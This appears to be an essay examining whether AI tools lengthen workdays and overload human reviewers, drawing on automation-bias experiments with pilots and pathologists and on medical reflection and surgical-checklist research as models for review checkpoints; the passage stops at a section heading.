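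The longer workday reported for 2026 may not mean more time worked. Tech Times UK describes the measure as a "workday span". If the span runs from a person's first recorded activity to the last, one prompt at eight in the evening would add hours to it but only a minute of work. That would still be evidence of work spreading into free time, as it did at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, but it would not show that people worked 90 minutes more.

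ActivTrak has a commercial reason to emphasise such findings. In its March release, the company warns of a "growing AI measurement gap", and it markets its products as a way to close that gap by measuring how AI affects work. The release also includes less alarming results, such as the shorter workday and a 22% fall in the share of employees at risk of burnout, but the headlines were about the increases. The same concern applies to a poll for Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 46% of the AI users in the poll said they were expected to handle more after they started using AI.

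### Fatigue from overseeing AI

A working day can become more tiring without getting longer. The Boston Consulting Group survey that linked heavy AI oversight with more mental fatigue covered workers at large companies. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues reported it in the *Harvard Business Review* article *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using AI tools excessively or constantly monitoring them, and conclude that it can increase errors, decision overload and the wish to quit.

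Respondents reported their own errors, and nobody checked their work. This is a serious limitation because people who accept a wrong AI answer without noticing cannot report it, so over-reliance could be common without appearing in the survey. Tired people may also remember their mistakes more readily or judge themselves more harshly, which would exaggerate the link between fatigue and error. The survey is better evidence that some people find AI oversight exhausting than that exhaustion makes them worse at it.

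ActivTrak's finding that burnout risk fell does not contradict this, because its software can record long hours and weekend work but not how tired people feel after an hour of checking an AI's reasoning. An employee whose logs show an ordinary eight-hour day could still be exhausted.

### Separating hours, scope, density and strain

"More work" can mean longer hours, a wider range of tasks, more activity per hour, or more strain. The studies measured different combinations of these.

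| Study | Hours | Scope | Density | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Less email, including outside regular hours | No detected change | More time in stretches without email | – |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | No measurable change in recorded hours | New tasks for a minority | Most who saved time spent some on other tasks | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | Longer in exposed occupations | – | – | Less satisfaction with work-life balance |
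| ActivTrak, March 2026 | Average day 2% shorter | – | More time in work software, less focus time | Lower estimated burnout risk |
| ActivTrak, autumn 2026 | Longer spans among AI users | – | – | – |
| Bedard and colleagues | – | – | – | Fatigue from using and monitoring AI |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when working hours are separated from the scope and density of work. Workers in Denmark took on new tasks in the time they saved, so their hours didn't change. The shorter average day in ActivTrak's first report could also have been denser. Ranganathan and Ye's findings were mostly about scope, density and strain, and the Danish records don't rule them out.

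Two disagreements remain between studies that measured much the same thing. One is over email, and the other is over working hours, which rose in the American diaries and in ActivTrak's comparison of AI users with non-users but not in the Danish records. Unpaid work may explain some of the disagreement over hours. Selection and other changes in the same years probably explain more, since the longer hours appear only in studies that either did not observe AI use or did not follow the same people over time.

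Hours may be the least informative of the four for human oversight. A person who saves an hour with AI and spends it producing more AI drafts has more output to judge in the same working hours. None of these studies counted how many AI outputs people had to judge or how long they spent on each. The Danish survey comes closest because it recorded new checking tasks, and its results suggest that a small share of users had this kind of work in 2024.

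### Early assistants and later agents

The two studies with the strongest designs cover only early tools. The Copilot trial ended in October 2024 and the Danish records end in December 2024. Ranganathan and Ye began their observations in April 2025, when some employees were already running several agents in parallel. ActivTrak's second analysis covers mid-2026.

The difference between the tools could matter a great deal. An assistant that summarises an email thread shortens a task its user already had, and the user sees the summary straight away. An agent can keep producing work while its user is in a meeting, and the user has to find time to check it later. Three agents that each finish a piece of work every half hour would produce 48 pieces in an eight-hour day, and checking each piece for ten minutes would take all eight hours.

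Jaffe (2026), who co-led the Copilot trial, notes in *The Effect of AI on Work and Labor* that people are often bad at monitoring, sometimes worse than at doing the task themselves, and that AI's volume and speed can make monitoring harder. A person who lacks the time, authority or expertise to override the AI may end up as a "moral crumple zone", there mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong. The two hours of email time saved in the trial don't show what happens when the tool's output grows faster than the time available for checking it.

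Timing does not explain everything, however. The longer days in the American diaries date from 2023, when the tools were simplest, and ActivTrak's before-and-after data include the same early chatbots that Danish workers used. Heavy use of agents was also far from universal by 2026. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), ActivTrak's analysis of 120,620 users up to the middle of that year, found that AI was still rarely an integral part of people's workflows.

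AI's effects on working time may be uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. In the survey, 55% of workers did not use AI regularly, while 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week. That 9% accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Their savings are self-reported, but far exceed the 3% of working time that the average Danish user reported saving in 2024.

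If workload creep is concentrated in a similar group, it will barely change national averages. If those 9% each worked four extra hours a week and nobody else's hours changed, the average across all workers would rise by about 22 minutes, less than 1% of a 40-hour week. A software team could be overwhelmed with AI output even if the typical office worker noticed little change.

The evidence that AI lengthens the working day is weak. There is stronger evidence that it gives some people more to check, but this comes mainly from surveys and one company. No one has yet run a trial that could settle both questions. Such a trial would give agents to whole teams at random, so that expectations within a team could change. It would record evening and weekend work as well as contracted hours, and count the outputs each person had to check.

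## Pilots and pathologists: does a heavier load increase deference to machines?

Records of working time cannot show whether busy people judge AI output less well, so researchers have to vary people's workload, keep the machine's errors the same, and count the errors people fail to catch. They have done this in flight simulators since the early 1990s and, more recently, with pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. In the simulator, people with several tasks missed automation failures that people with a single task caught easily. Pathology experts working against a countdown gave an AI's estimates more weight but did not adopt its errors more often.

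### Missed failures in the flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 people did a manual tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

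The routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changeable one, which Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

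Complacency therefore depended on both competing demands on attention and a machine that behaved the same way for long enough. Both conditions are common where people work with AI. An employee who writes a report while three agents run in the background has a job much like the one in the simulator. Companies also don't periodically make their commercial AI systems less reliable to keep users alert.

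Parasuraman and Manzey explain such results through attention in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. People with several tasks must divide their attention, and a task that a machine usually handles well is an obvious one to neglect. Because the machine is usually right, failing to check it rarely has consequences, and people may check it even less over time. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention also plays a part in automation bias. People may fail to look for evidence against a machine's advice, or look at the evidence without taking it in. If they are right, telling an overloaded person to be careful will not help much unless some other task can wait.

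The students in Skitka's simulator experiment also had several tasks. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. The experiment tested how an automated aid affected these busy students, but because they all had the same tasks, it couldn't show whether a heavier load would have made them defer to the aid more.

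The aid did not make the work feel lighter. Students who had it rated the session just as difficult as those without it did, and tracked the target no better. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, and only one followed none. The students who most agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

### Which remedies worked in the simulator

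Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 of them working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and made all the responses. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The students also received one of three kinds of training. The first group learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and the second that they *must*. The third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

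Only the training about errors measurably reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.31 for those who had to check and 3.84 for those who could check but didn't have to. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error.

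A second person might fail to help because people often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic. A company that assigns a second reviewer to AI output may benefit less than it expects for the same reasons if that reviewer also has a backlog.

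The "Verify" prompt resembles a reflection checkpoint, but students could press the button without checking anything. Its failure is a reason to doubt simple reminders, but it is weaker evidence against pauses that require a written answer. The prompt also could not have prevented omission errors directly, because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. The same limit applies to any checkpoint triggered by an AI recommendation. If an AI tool overlooks a fault in some code and reports nothing, the checkpoint never starts.

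Training about errors worked better, although students who had it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate. But Skitka compared the groups only on omission and commission errors, so the trained students may also have ignored more of the aid's correct instructions. They followed 21 percentage points fewer wrong instructions than the students who learned only that they could check. If 94% of the instructions were right, as in the first experiment, and both kinds of mistake were equally serious, the training would lower overall accuracy if students rejected even 1.4 percentage points more of the right ones.

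Another possible remedy is accountability, the expectation of having to justify what one did. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. Accountability for other goals did not have the same benefit. This matters for workload creep because Ranganathan and Ye found that expectations rose as people saw how much their colleagues were getting done. Employees who feel answerable mainly for how much they produce have no extra reason to check whether their work is right.

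The benefit of accountability did not carry over to professional pilots. Mosier and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation could mislead them. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Perhaps pilots already feel accountable because they are responsible for passengers' lives, so an experimenter can add little.

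The pilots' own accounts provide some evidence for that. Those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only in an analysis after the experiment, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A checkpoint that asks people to explain a decision they have already made could draw out similar false memories, and the check would then look more careful in the written record than it was.

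### Three papers about one pathology experiment

More recent evidence comes from three papers on pathology. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) set out to measure automation bias under time pressure. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked whether experts prefer AI advice that agrees with them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis in the first paper.

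All three papers analyse the same experiment with 28 people, so they do not separately confirm that time pressure increases reliance on AI. The number of participants, their professions, the images and the time limit are identical, and the first two papers also report the same test result for reliance.

The participants were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other laboratory professional. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests work properly only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample, miss a mutation and point doctors towards the wrong treatment. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage at a glance, and they often disagree.

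The participants first estimated the percentage in 20 images without help. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images again, this time seeing an AI system's estimate and the cells it had detected. Rosbach and colleagues used the output of a working system rather than made-up estimates. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest, partly because it had been trained on only one of the three collections the images came from.

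In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. A bar at the top of the screen changed colour as time ran out, and after seven and a half seconds the software blurred the image and the AI's output. People could still submit an answer after the countdown ended. Rosbach and colleagues first planned a limit of about seven seconds, but pilot testers found it too short, so the team chose the average time the fastest of those testers took per image.

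### How often the AI led experts astray

Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. A case counted as automation bias if the expert's first estimate, made without the AI, was correct, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both wrong. For example, if the true figure is 30%, an expert who first says 32%, then sees an AI estimate of 18% and answers 22%, has gone from a correct answer to a wrong one.

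This happened in 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates, but automation bias could occur only when the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases must be higher. If such cases made up a fifth of the estimates, for instance, the experts would have given in about a third of the time. The AI may not have caused every change, though. Nobody judged the images twice without AI, and an expert who estimates 27% one week could easily say 23% two weeks later.

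The AI also led experts to correct some of their mistakes. They moved to its side of the 25% line 67 times, correcting a wrong answer in 29 cases and making a right answer wrong in 38. Even so, their estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI. This is possible because an estimate far from the line can improve a lot without crossing it, while a small shift near the line can change the classification. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the round with AI always came second.

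The table compares the main results with and without the countdown. Errors are in percentage points of tumour cells, and the last two rows measure how much weight the experts gave the AI.

| Measure | No countdown | Countdown | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 | None |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 | None |
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 | Significant (*p* = 0.045, one-tailed) |
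| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 | Not significant |
| Relative reliance on AI | 0.48 | 0.54 | Significant (*p* = 0.017) |
| Weight of AI estimate in a statistical model | 0.41 | 0.48 | None |

The claim that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent comes from the first two rows. Rosbach and colleagues present both comparisons as descriptive because they had too few cases for their usual tests. The average error in the affected cases was 8.4 points larger with the countdown. But errors varied widely between cases, so this difference has a standard error of about 6 points, if the cases were independent, and could easily be due to chance.

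The identical frequencies are also inconclusive. With only 19 cases in each condition, the countdown could have raised or lowered the rate by about four percentage points without the experiment detecting it. An increase from 7% to 11% would matter a great deal in a hospital.

The countdown may also have been too mild to have much effect. It did not significantly reduce accuracy across the two rounds combined. The significant result for estimates without AI comes from a one-tailed test, which tests only for a change in the expected direction and is easier to pass.

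### Whether the experts relied on the AI too much

The strongest evidence that the countdown changed behaviour is the increase in relative reliance. Let *I* be an expert's initial estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the expert's final estimate. Relative reliance is then

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

A reliance score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its figure. An expert who moves from 20% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40% has gone halfway, which gives 0.5. The countdown raised the average from 0.48 to 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues also sorted the experts into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Each step up was associated with a reliance score 0.06 lower, a difference about as large as the countdown's effect.

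People can rely more on AI without over-relying on it. Without AI, the experts' average error was 1.7 points larger when they had to hurry. The AI's estimates were the same with or without the countdown. People whose own judgement has become less accurate should give more weight to an adviser whose accuracy hasn't changed. With the AI's help, hurrying added only half a point to the average error, so the experts may have adapted sensibly.

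They gave less weight to the AI's estimates when these were less accurate than their own, but they didn't manage to ignore them.

Part of the increase in reliance may not be real. The formula counts any change between the two estimates as movement in response to the AI, including random changes and changes away from its advice. If hurried estimates vary more, relative reliance will rise even if the AI has no more influence. The statistical model in the last row of the table accounts for the direction of changes, but unreliable first estimates could make the AI's weight look larger in that model too.

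Rosbach and colleagues' paper on agreement appears to add a separate effect of time pressure. When the experts' final answers were wrong, they had given an AI estimate more weight if it was close to their own first estimate and wrong in the same direction (0.60, against 0.43 for estimates further away). This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The researchers conclude that the countdown weakened this bias, because the link between how close the AI's estimate was to the expert's first estimate and how closely the expert then followed it fell from 0.65 to 0.56.

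But as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, people who gave every AI estimate the same weight could also produce that link. If they raised this weight under time pressure, the link would weaken without any change in confirmation bias. The weaker link may therefore be another measure of the same increase in reliance.

Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and work by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. The difference may depend on how long it takes to use the advice. In the pathology experiment, the AI's answer was a single number, and copying it was the quickest way to finish. An employee with an hour before a meeting might ignore a ten-page AI analysis and go with a first impression, but would probably accept a one-line summary.

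Heavy workloads are not the only cause of over-reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found automation bias among people with only one task, possibly because the machine's answers were hard to verify. If so, making the output easier to check would help more than reducing a reviewer's workload.

### Countdowns and backlogs

Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. People with a backlog can choose how to divide their time. A pathologist with 60 samples might accept the AI's answer on the easy ones and spend several minutes on a doubtful one. That could work better than giving each sample ten seconds, if the pathologist can tell which ones are doubtful. If not, the AI's most plausible mistakes will be among the cases that get the least attention.

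The experts also spent little time under pressure. Ten images at ten seconds each take 100 seconds, so an expert who kept to the countdown spent less than two minutes of each round on it. In the flight simulator, complacency became clear only after about 20 minutes. Complacency that took that long to develop would probably not have appeared in the pathology experiment.

Even the simulator sessions lasted only half an hour, while Ranganathan and Ye watched work expand over eight months. Over months, people can become worn out, as many respondents who oversaw AI in the Boston Consulting Group survey said they were. They may also stop checking a tool that has been right for weeks. But they also have time to learn. An engineer who has reviewed hundreds of AI-written changes may know the kinds of mistake the tool tends to make, whereas the pathologists saw the AI's estimates for only 20 images.

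People with expanding workloads can also put off a review, refuse a task or ask a colleague to produce less. The experiments did not allow such responses, because the pathologists had to give an estimate for every image and the students could not turn off their gauges. The experiments therefore show how people divide their attention once they have been given the work, but not how much of it they would have taken on.

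## Diagnostic reflection and surgical time-outs in medicine

Doctors used structured pauses long before they had AI advice, and researchers who study AI-assisted decisions borrowed the idea from them. Doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis, and surgical teams pause before operating. Telling doctors to slow down has done little for their accuracy, but having them list the evidence for and against a diagnosis seems to help with difficult cases. When hospitals introduced surgical checklists, complications fell sharply in some and barely changed in others.

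### Forcing strategies and the diagnostic time-out

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry catalogued 32 biases that can distort a diagnosis and proposed teaching doctors to counter them with cognitive forcing strategies. These are mental routines in which the doctor notices a situation where a particular bias is likely, then deliberately takes a step that works against it. A diagnostic time-out is a general-purpose version in which the doctor pauses briefly before finalizing a diagnosis and asks what else could explain the findings.

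*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) used a hand X-ray showing a broken metacarpal, one of the bones in the palm, and a dislocation near the fingertip. A doctor who spots the fracture may stop looking, an error known as search satisficing, and the patient could go home with the dislocation untreated. A doctor trained in Croskerry's approach is meant to recognise that people often stop after finding one injury, and to check the other bones and joints before going on. In a time-out, the doctor might also ask whether the fracture explains all of the pain.

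A forcing strategy works only if the clinician remembers to use it. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* questions whether clinicians remember in a busy setting, because people absorbed in a task can find it hard to act on their intentions. A forcing function in software has an advantage because it can delay the decision until the person responds.

### Telling doctors to be careful

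Sherbino and colleagues tested Croskerry's approach on 191 final-year medical students during a four-week placement in emergency medicine. In the first week, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. The other 46 studied on their own. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed six test cases in their final exam.

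In the cases with two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the untrained students looked for the second. In the cases where a common diagnosis was tempting but wrong, 45% of each group found the right one. The researchers had not assigned students at random, and with so few untrained students they could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

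In two further cases with only one correct diagnosis, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained ones reported a second problem that did not exist. The students were generally willing to keep looking but could not tell when there was more to find, and a reminder to look again does not teach that skill. With AI advice, the equivalent would be a reviewer who objects as often to sound output as to faulty output.

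In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested whether telling doctors to slow down made their diagnoses more accurate. They gave 20 computer-based cases to 204 second-year residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training. They told the 96 residents tested in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 tested in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent 89 seconds on each case and the quick group spent 69, but their accuracy was nearly the same, at 45.0% and 44.5% respectively.

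Wrong diagnoses also took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones. Hard cases take longer and produce more errors, so this difference does not mean that thinking did harm. But it does suggest that many of these residents failed because they lacked knowledge rather than time.

Tools that prompt people to watch for bias have a mixed record too. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a randomised online trial of one such tool with medical professionals from Britain, Ireland and North America. According to Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2020), the tool had no measurable effect on bias, although interviews suggested it improved the subjective quality of people's thinking. If people can feel they are reasoning better without becoming more accurate, a company cannot judge a reflection checkpoint by asking employees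 whether it helped.

Training focused on one condition may work better. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins on the diagnosis of bipolar disorder in children. Mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases designed to test for specific mistakes.

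### Listing the evidence for and against

Sílvia Mamede and colleagues developed a more demanding pause called deliberate reflection. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out the steps:

1. Read the case and give an initial diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it and the findings that speak against it.
3. List findings that the diagnosis would lead one to expect but that are absent.
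4. Propose alternative diagnoses and go through the same steps for each.

The doctor then makes a final decision. This procedure has the doctor recheck the evidence with particular questions in mind, which an instruction to be careful does not do. The third step is useful because people easily overlook what isn't there.

In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008), 42 residents in Brazil diagnosed 16 cases, some by quick pattern recognition and some by reflection. Reflection improved their accuracy on complex, unusual cases and made no difference on simple ones. The average benefit across all cases was not statistically significant. A hospital that required reflection for every patient would therefore spend much of the extra time on diagnoses that doctors would have got right anyway.

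Reflection can also help when recent experience misleads a doctor. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which residents diagnosed new cases, some of which resembled cases they had just seen. Second-year residents tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis, and reflection helped them correct it. First-year residents did not show this bias, perhaps because they had fewer memories of similar patients.

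The closest medical parallel to AI advice is a diagnosis suggested by another doctor. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of training in orthopaedics, describes an experiment in which 79 third-year residents saw written cases with a referral diagnosis. When that diagnosis was misleading, reflection reduced the share of answers confirming it from 25.9% to 17.6%. When it was correct, reflection raised accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%. A pause that helped in both situations would meet the break-even condition no matter how often the adviser was right. But this is a single experiment, and most checkpoints probably cannot be relied on to help in both situations. These residents also had a lot of room to improve, since without reflection they got about half the cases wrong even when the referral was right.

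### Does the guidance matter?

Comparing these experiments with those that only urged caution suggests that guided pauses work better than unguided ones. The one trial here that compared them directly had less clear results. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues recruited 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss specialist exam in internal medicine. Each physician wrote down a quick diagnosis for each of eight difficult cases, then saw each case again before giving a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to one of four instructions for the second look. Scores run from 0 to 1.

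| Instruction for the second look | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| List findings in favour | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| List findings against | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Across all four groups, the average rose from 0.22 to 0.26, or about a third of a diagnosis over eight cases. The three guided groups gained more than the unguided one, but the four groups' final scores did not differ significantly, and the trial was too small to detect minor differences. Some of the gain may have come from having more time, because the researchers had asked for the first answer as quickly as possible.

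Physicians who listed only findings against their diagnosis did not benefit more than those who listed findings in its favour. In this trial, going back to the case may have mattered more than which side the physician argued. This is relevant to Ranganathan and Ye's decision pause, which asks for one counterargument.

Guided reflection also has limits when people know too little. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) compared first impressions with a short and a long guided reflection among 186 students, and neither version improved accuracy. In *Adding guidance to deliberate reflection improves medical student's diagnostic accuracy*, students made more accurate diagnoses when they received cues or worked examples than when they reflected freely. These aids give students some of the knowledge that an experienced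 doctor would recall unaided. In a later test, only the senior students kept the benefit on complex cases.

Reviews of this research favour the guided approach. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two, by Lambe and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues, that rank deliberate reflection among the most consistently successful ways to improve diagnostic accuracy. Mamede's group developed the method and ran much of the supporting research, so more independent trials would be valuable. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), a review that Norman co-wrote, concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. Norman is sceptical of slowing down, but this conclusion is compatible with Mamede's results, since Mamede and colleagues suggest that reflection works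 by bringing relevant knowledge to mind and reordering it.

If reflection helps mainly with hard cases, doctors need to know which cases are hard. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes Steven Pauker and John Wong, who argued that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical" and that nobody had shown how to tell when a mental shortcut was going wrong. A doctor's confidence may be a poor guide. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, an experiment on skin conditions, reflection made students more accurate but barely changed their confidence, which matched their accuracy no better than before.

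Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, a 2025 review, notes that researchers have studied doctors' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations. Thousands of hospitals, by contrast, have used surgical checklists with real patients.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The pause before the incision is the surgical time-out. Everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure and the part of the body. The surgeon describes any critical steps. The team also confirms that the patient received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

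Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals began using the checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, did the same for 101 hospitals in a province that had begun to require public reports on checklist use. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, introducing the checklist to five surgical specialties one after another in random order so that those still waiting could serve as controls.

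| Study | Operations without / with checklist | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 / 3,955 | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 / 106,370 | 3.86% → 3.82% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 / 2,263 (checklist completed) | 19.9% → 11.5% | 1.6% → 1.0% |

The changes in deaths and complications were statistically significant in the eight-hospital study but not in Ontario. In Norway, both fell, but only the fall in complications was significant.

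The eight hospitals' results also suggest how the checklist worked. At one hospital, it prompted staff to do something specific that they had often failed to do. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, which accounts for most of the fall in complications there. At another hospital, teams were already carrying out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients. That share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, since none of the hospitals had held formal team briefings before, but so could the staff's awareness of being in a study.

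### Why Ontario's results were different

One explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. Before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effect of a checklist from the effects of anything else that changes at the same time. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this problem, but they also chose hospitals whose managers supported the project and gave each one a full-time data collector. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues point out that their study had the same basic design but covered almost every hospital in the province. Complications fell significantly at six of the hospitals and rose significantly at three, so the checklist would have looked like a success if only the six had published their results.

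Supporters of the checklist blame the way Ontario introduced it. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody audited those figures. Taylor, Leitch and colleagues, writing in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, recall surgeons at Urbach's institution who needed repeated reminders to take it seriously. Ontario also required no formal team training. Haynes and Gawande, debating Urbach and Dimick in *Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), contrast this with Scotland, where a programme with more support coincided with a 39% fall in surgical deaths. Deaths among patients who did not have surgery showed no such change.

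Comparing operations in which the team completed the checklist with those in which it did not can overstate the checklist's benefit, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues describe such a comparison at a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist compulsory. Teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell by 77% among those patients but did not fall among the others. Much of the apparent benefit probably reflects differences in how sick the patients in each group already were.

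The checklist may also have a real effect that is much smaller than the first study suggested. The Ontario estimate is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out a halving but not a worthwhile benefit. A fall of 0.06 percentage points across 106,370 operations would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months. Many of the checklist's steps were already standard in Canadian hospitals, so there was less to correct.

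The Norwegian trial makes it hard to dismiss the checklist altogether. Urbach and Dimick object that its main result leaves out patients whose teams did not complete the checklist, but including them reduces the fall in complications only from 8.4 to 7.5 percentage points. They also object that staff knew when they were using the checklist. This objection is stronger, because the surgeons and ward doctors recorded the complications themselves. Another weakness is that the trial randomised only five specialties. The checklist probably prevents some complications when teams use it properly, but the claim that it halves deaths is doubtful. Ontario's data cannot show whether the checklist itself is weak or teams there used it poorly.

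### From the operating room to AI output

Someone can verify the answers to most items on the surgical checklist, such as whether the patient has had the antibiotic. The question "Is there a counterargument?" has no verifiable answer, and nearly any sentence will satisfy it. At a checkpoint, reviewers could state whether they have run the tests on AI-written code, or name the source for the market size in an AI-written market analysis. These checks catch only the faults that someone anticipated. Finding other faults requires something closer to deliberate reflection, which takes longer and demands more expertise.

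Product managers who have just started writing code with AI may lack that expertise. They are more like the students who did not benefit from guided reflection, and would probably gain more from a worked example or an engineer's help.

The doctors who reflected on their diagnoses had usually made those diagnoses themselves. People who review AI output often see the AI's answer before they have formed an opinion, so their reflection may start from the AI's framing. Some forcing functions in AI interfaces address this by asking people for their own answer before showing the AI's.

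A checklist would also lengthen a code review proportionally more than an operation. Taylor and colleagues describe the surgical checklist as a two-minute exercise, which adds less than 2% to a two-hour operation but would add 50% to a four-minute code review. An engineer with a long queue of reviews would have good reason to tick the boxes without looking, and the company's records could then resemble Ontario's, with nearly perfect compliance and little sign of a benefit.

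Records of who skipped the pause can also mislead. People are most likely to skip it when they are rushed, which may also be when they make the most mistakes. If so, comparing decisions with and without a completed pause will make the pause look more effective than it is. A fairer comparison would count every decision made under the rule, including those where people ignored it.

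## Three ways to make people think before accepting AI advice

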